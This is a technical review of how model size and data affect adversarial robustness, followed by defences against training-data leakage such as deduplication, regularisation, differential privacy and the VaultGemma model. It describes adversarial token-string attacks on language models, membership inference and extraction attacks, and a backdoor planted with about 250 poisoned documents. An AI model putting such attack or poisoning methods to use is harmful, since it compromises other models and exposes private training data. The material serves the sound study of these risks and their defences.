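Larger networks can be more robust even without adversarial training. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* reports that widening three ordinary classifiers reduced their error under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper repeated its tests with AutoAttack and checked that its attacks had not simply failed, which earlier studies had not done. The experiments were small, with at most 20,000 training images.

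For adversarially trained classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the results of many training runs. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they used diffusion models to generate up to 100 million more for each run. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, mostly showing each image once. One version of the law is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The constants B and E depend on image quality, which they measured by how closely the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. With one of their better image generators, the loss levels off at 0.56. With perfect images it would level off at 0.48.

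When the images are good, parameters and images should increase at nearly the same rate, according to the scaling law. The Chinchilla study recommended the same for language models' parameters and data. With ten times the compute, a network should have about 3.0 times the parameters and train on 3.3 times the images. By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for its data. It had 267 million parameters and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more data reached 71.59%. The largest run in the study reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

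The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model needed. A prediction so far beyond the data is uncertain, but this one suggests that scaling up current methods is not a practical way to reach that level.

To find out whether people would do better, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

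The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Three researchers are a very small sample, and the attack had altered the images to fool the model rather than people. The invalid images still show that perfect robust accuracy is not a sensible target on this benchmark.

Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in July 2026, which has the same basic architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% robust accuracy after adding a new final stage to Bartoldson and colleagues' model. The stage chooses the class whose typical features are closest to those of the image. It raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to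 91.9%. Its predictions can change abruptly, which makes the usual gradient-based attacks unreliable, so Wang designed a different test. The 76.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the leaderboard results, and a better attack might reduce it.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found even smaller returns from compute in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with 36 million to 266 million parameters. The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. They used at most a million generated images, a hundredth of the largest datasets Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their scaling law, so a shortage of data probably limited the gains from larger models. Models trained with generated images improved faster with compute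 than those trained without them. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues failed to reproduce a published result of 63.58%, reaching 59.92% with what they believed was the same method, so small details of training can matter more than a large increase in compute.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often altering a correctly classified image made a model misclassify it. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower with each tenfold increase in parameters. But the larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not separate the two effects. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on carefully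 selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

These alterations included geometric patterns, changes in artistic style and ordinary corruptions such as blur. None of them used the models' gradients, so good results on them do not imply robustness to AutoAttack.

### Language models

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so attacks on language models usually add or replace tokens. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks that add a short string of tokens to the input. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive.

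Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Robustness varied less with size among the Qwen2.5 models. Howe and colleagues suggest this is partly because those models cover a narrower range of sizes and partly because they were all trained on a very large dataset of 18 trillion tokens.

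Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from over 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image classifiers. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute in total because each round required more.

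The protection carried over only partly to new attacks. All models trained against attacks that add tokens to the end of the input also resisted a weaker method of choosing those tokens. When the attacker inserted the tokens slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the very beginning.

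Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. For every model size they tested on the spam task, when the compute used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to maintain a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually need less compute than attack, but only if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested. Most of these results concern classifiers. In the one test of generated text, larger Qwen2.5 models were better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think size helped more consistently there because those models had already had safety training.

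## Defences: deduplication, regularisation and differential privacy

Developers have three main defences against a model leaking its training data. Deduplication removes repeated text from the data, regularisation limits how closely the model fits its training examples, and differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the model. Adversarial training protects a model against altered inputs but does not stop this leakage.

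### Removing repeated text

Language models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing the extra copies should therefore sharply reduce extraction of training data, even though it barely changes the ratio of data to capacity.

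Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tested deduplication on C4, a web dataset in which one 61-word passage appeared 61,036 times. One method deletes the extra copies of any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. The other deletes whole documents that are nearly identical to another. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the data and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.93% of the generated tokens belonged to a run of 50 or more copied from the training set. Deleting repeated runs reduced this to 0.14%, and deleting near-identical documents reduced it to 0.19%.

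Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from two of these models. The model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training set, while the one trained without repeated runs of text produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication weakened membership inference on the copied text less consistently. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for an attack that compares the model's loss with the length of the compressed text, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for one that uses another language model as a reference. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a deduplicated model still copies may be unusual, which would make them easier to recognise.

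Deduplication does little harm to general performance. Lee and colleagues found that it did not worsen perplexity overall and sometimes lowered it by up to 10%, while making datasets up to 19% smaller. They did not study the drawbacks, but noted that answering factual questions from memory requires memorisation. Lines that credit an author also tend to recur, so deduplication may delete the credit and keep the text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes deduplication as standard practice and mentions a gentler method that gives repeated text less weight instead of deleting it.

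Deduplication leaves some repeated text in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences that originally occurred fewer than 35 times. It did not help with sequences that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the method missed some copies. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly. The models made one and a half passes over the deduplicated data, which brought back some of the repetition.

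Near-duplicates are harder to remove. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how well a membership inference attack could recognise the original passages.

| Versions of each passage in the data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
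| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Four evenly spaced token replacements were enough to defeat a filter for exact 50-token matches. In the Pile, almost 30% of repeated sequences also had a near-duplicate differing by at most four tokens. A later version of the research appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with 10% of their text changed contribute 60% to 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

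### When regularisation reduces leakage

Regularisation can make membership inference easier, even though it often narrows the generalisation gap. Tan, Mason and colleagues proved this for their linear regression model, in which all the features vary equally and the attacker does not know an example's true value. When the model had far more parameters than examples, a stronger ridge penalty (a penalty on squared weights) increased the attacker's advantage.

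The penalty shrinks predictions on both training examples and new inputs, but the attacker knows the training method and can allow for this. The attack depends on the ratio between the variances of the two sets of predictions. The penalty most affects weights in directions where the training inputs vary little, and these weights add a lot of variation to predictions on new inputs. The penalty therefore shrinks predictions on new inputs proportionally more than predictions on training examples.

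If the model has g parameters per training example and uses only a small fraction of the relevant features, the theorem's formulas imply that the variance ratio rises from g − 1 without a penalty to g + 1 with a very strong one. At g = 10, the best attacker's advantage rises from 0.48 to 0.52. This small increase depends on the attacker not knowing the true values. An attacker who knew them could identify every training example of the unpenalised model by its zero error, and a penalty would remove that certainty.

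*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) studies membership inference attacks on classifiers, where the attacker knows the labels. Its theory covers logistic regression with a ridge penalty, on data with a few strong features and many weak ones, much as in benign overfitting. It also reports experiments on neural networks of different widths, regularised by early stopping.

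Adding parameters alone made these models more accurate but also made them leak more. Beyond a certain point, stronger regularisation reduced both leakage and accuracy. The larger models lost less accuracy for the same reduction in leakage, so at equal accuracy a larger, well-regularised model could leak less than a smaller one.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. The linear theorem fixes the number of parameters and strengthens the penalty, regardless of the effect on accuracy. The classifier study varies model size and regularisation together and compares equally accurate models. The data and the attacker's knowledge also differ, so neither result gives a general rule for choosing a penalty.

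### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the probability of each possible trained model. Suppose S and S′ are datasets that differ in one example, and O is any set of possible models. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every O,

P(training on S gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on S′ gives a model in O) + δ

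A smaller privacy budget (ε) gives a stronger guarantee. The second parameter, δ, is usually tiny and allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit.

Developers usually meet this condition with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a random batch of examples and calculates separately how each one would change the parameters. It clips any change longer than a limit C, scaling it down to length C. It adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model. Clipping limits the influence of each example, and the noise hides most of what remains. The amount of noise, the sampling method and the number of steps determine ε and δ.

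The definition puts a direct limit on membership inference. Let O be the set of models for which an attacker would call a particular example a member. If the example was in the training data, the probability of getting a model in O is the true-positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so at a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, no attack can identify more than about 7.4% of members, even if the attacker has the model's weights and all the other training data. Average protection is weaker. ε = 2 still allows an attack with a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 12%, which gives the maximum advantage of 0.76. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the inequality sets no useful limit at a false-positive rate of 1%.

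### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Some documents occur up to seven times in the training mixture, and repeated sequences count as separate units.

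Larger batches make the noise smaller relative to the combined changes from the examples, so the team used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset. The table compares the model's benchmark scores with those of its ordinary counterpart (Gemma 3 1B) and a GPT-2 model from 2019.

| Model | ARC-Easy (science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | TriviaQA (recalling facts) |
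|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The team tested for memorisation by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from the training data, and also counted continuations within a 10% edit distance. VaultGemma produced no matches, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some. VaultGemma's true rate on such passages is therefore probably below about three in a million. The test covers only extraction, not membership inference.

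### Why rare examples bear the cost

VaultGemma's training settings roughly explain why it recalls facts so poorly. Each sequence enters about four batches and can push the parameters by at most C each time, or 4C in total. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.61C per step, which accumulates to about 194C over 100,000 equally large steps. The push from a fact found in a single sequence is too small to stand out from that noise, but a pattern shared by 1,000 sequences can push the parameters by up to about 4,000C. This estimate ignores changes in step size and the way later training overwrites earlier learning.

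Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact has to recur for a model to learn it in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances per pass. These thresholds come from a very small dataset, with five facts at each frequency, so they do not apply directly to a model like VaultGemma.

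A model that has not learned a fact may state something false instead. Ramesh and colleagues had models write Wikipedia-style articles and measured the share of claims supported by the real articles. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a model with more parameters trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the real articles existed.

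Fine-tuning showed a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on articles that included new AI topics. The supported share on those topics was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The difference between no privacy and ε = 16 was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not noticeably damage what the model already knew, but on the new topics it spread probability over more possible next tokens, which may make false continuations more likely.

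Feldman's long-tail argument would predict this loss of accuracy, since a model that cannot memorise rare examples will get more of them wrong. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, cites evidence that differential privacy widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that a smaller ε widens it further. Clipping and noise disproportionately affect classes with few examples.

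### Many copies and many poisoned examples

Differential privacy's guarantee for one example weakens exponentially when it is extended to a group of examples. If changing one example can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, changing k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kε). For seven copies of a private text at ε = 2, this limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Kandpal and colleagues therefore recommend deduplication even when developers use differential privacy.

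Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents. For 250 poisoned sequences, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, so the guarantee would allow a backdoor that almost never arises by chance to appear every time. The noise might not prevent this either. By the rough calculation for VaultGemma, 250 sequences that all teach the same behaviour could shift the parameters by about 1,000C, five times the accumulated noise.

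Private training may still weaken some poisoning attacks, since clipping limits how far each poisoned example can move the model. Duddu and colleagues cite studies that found this benefit, and a later one that instead attributed it to the particular clipping and noise settings.

### Side effects on other risks

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. It trains the model to keep its predictions stable under small changes to the training examples, but this stability carries over only partly to new examples, so the model responds differently to the two. Song, Shokri and Mittal reported the effect in 2019. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, also observed it in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but proved that adversarial training can reduce leakage in other circumstances.

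The proof uses a linear classifier and two classes of normally distributed data. Suppose each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 1. By Hayes's formulas, the gap between training and test loss is about 15% smaller under adversarial training than under ordinary training when there are 20 examples, but about 150 times larger when there are 1,000.

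With 1,000 examples, ordinary training almost always gives each weight the right sign. But an attacker who can change each feature by 1 can cancel its average signal, so in adversarial training the sign depends largely on noise in the training sample. If the attacker can change each feature by 2 or more, adversarial training always gives the smaller gap, although no classifier could resist changes that large.

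Duddu and colleagues attribute such side effects to overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence both, including dataset size, model capacity, the number of rare examples and how differently a model responds to training examples and other data. They predict that a defence will increase a risk if it increases a factor that raises that risk. Adversarial training, for example, makes a model's responses to training examples more distinctive, which helps membership inference.

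The framework's predictions agreed with most of the published results in the survey. Duddu and colleagues also used it to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. One prediction was that training a classifier to treat groups of people equally would make it harder to reconstruct the classifier's inputs, mainly when those inputs have few attributes.

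Other results fit the framework less well. When researchers removed the most memorised outliers and retrained the model, other examples became more exposed to membership inference, and neither model capacity nor dataset size affected this. Differential privacy can move the decision boundary closer to training examples, making adversarial examples easier to find, but one study found that privately trained models could be robust with suitable settings. Overfitting also appears to make it harder to infer general properties of a training set, and this remains unexplained. When factors conflict, the framework relies on expert judgement to decide which dominates, so its agreement with known results is weaker evidence than its two successful predictions.

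### Confining memorised text to removable neurons

Developers could also let a model memorise repeated text in a part of the network that they later remove. Attempts to find and delete the responsible neurons after ordinary training have had limited success, and the masking method described earlier harmed performance on new text.

*Memorization Sinks* proposes another method, MemSinks, which separates memorised text from general ability during training. Each sequence has an identifier that switches on the same set of memorisation neurons every time the sequence recurs. Those neurons can store the details of the sequence, while the rest of the network learns from all the text. Removing the memorisation neurons after training should remove the details but preserve general ability. In tests with about a billion parameters and a billion tokens, the method isolated memorised text effectively and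 the models still generalised well.

MemSinks changes where a network stores repeated text to reduce extraction, but it offers no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy. It also depends on recognising repeated sequences. A near-duplicate with a different identifier will activate different memorisation neurons, so the wording it shares with the original may end up in the part of the network that developers keep.
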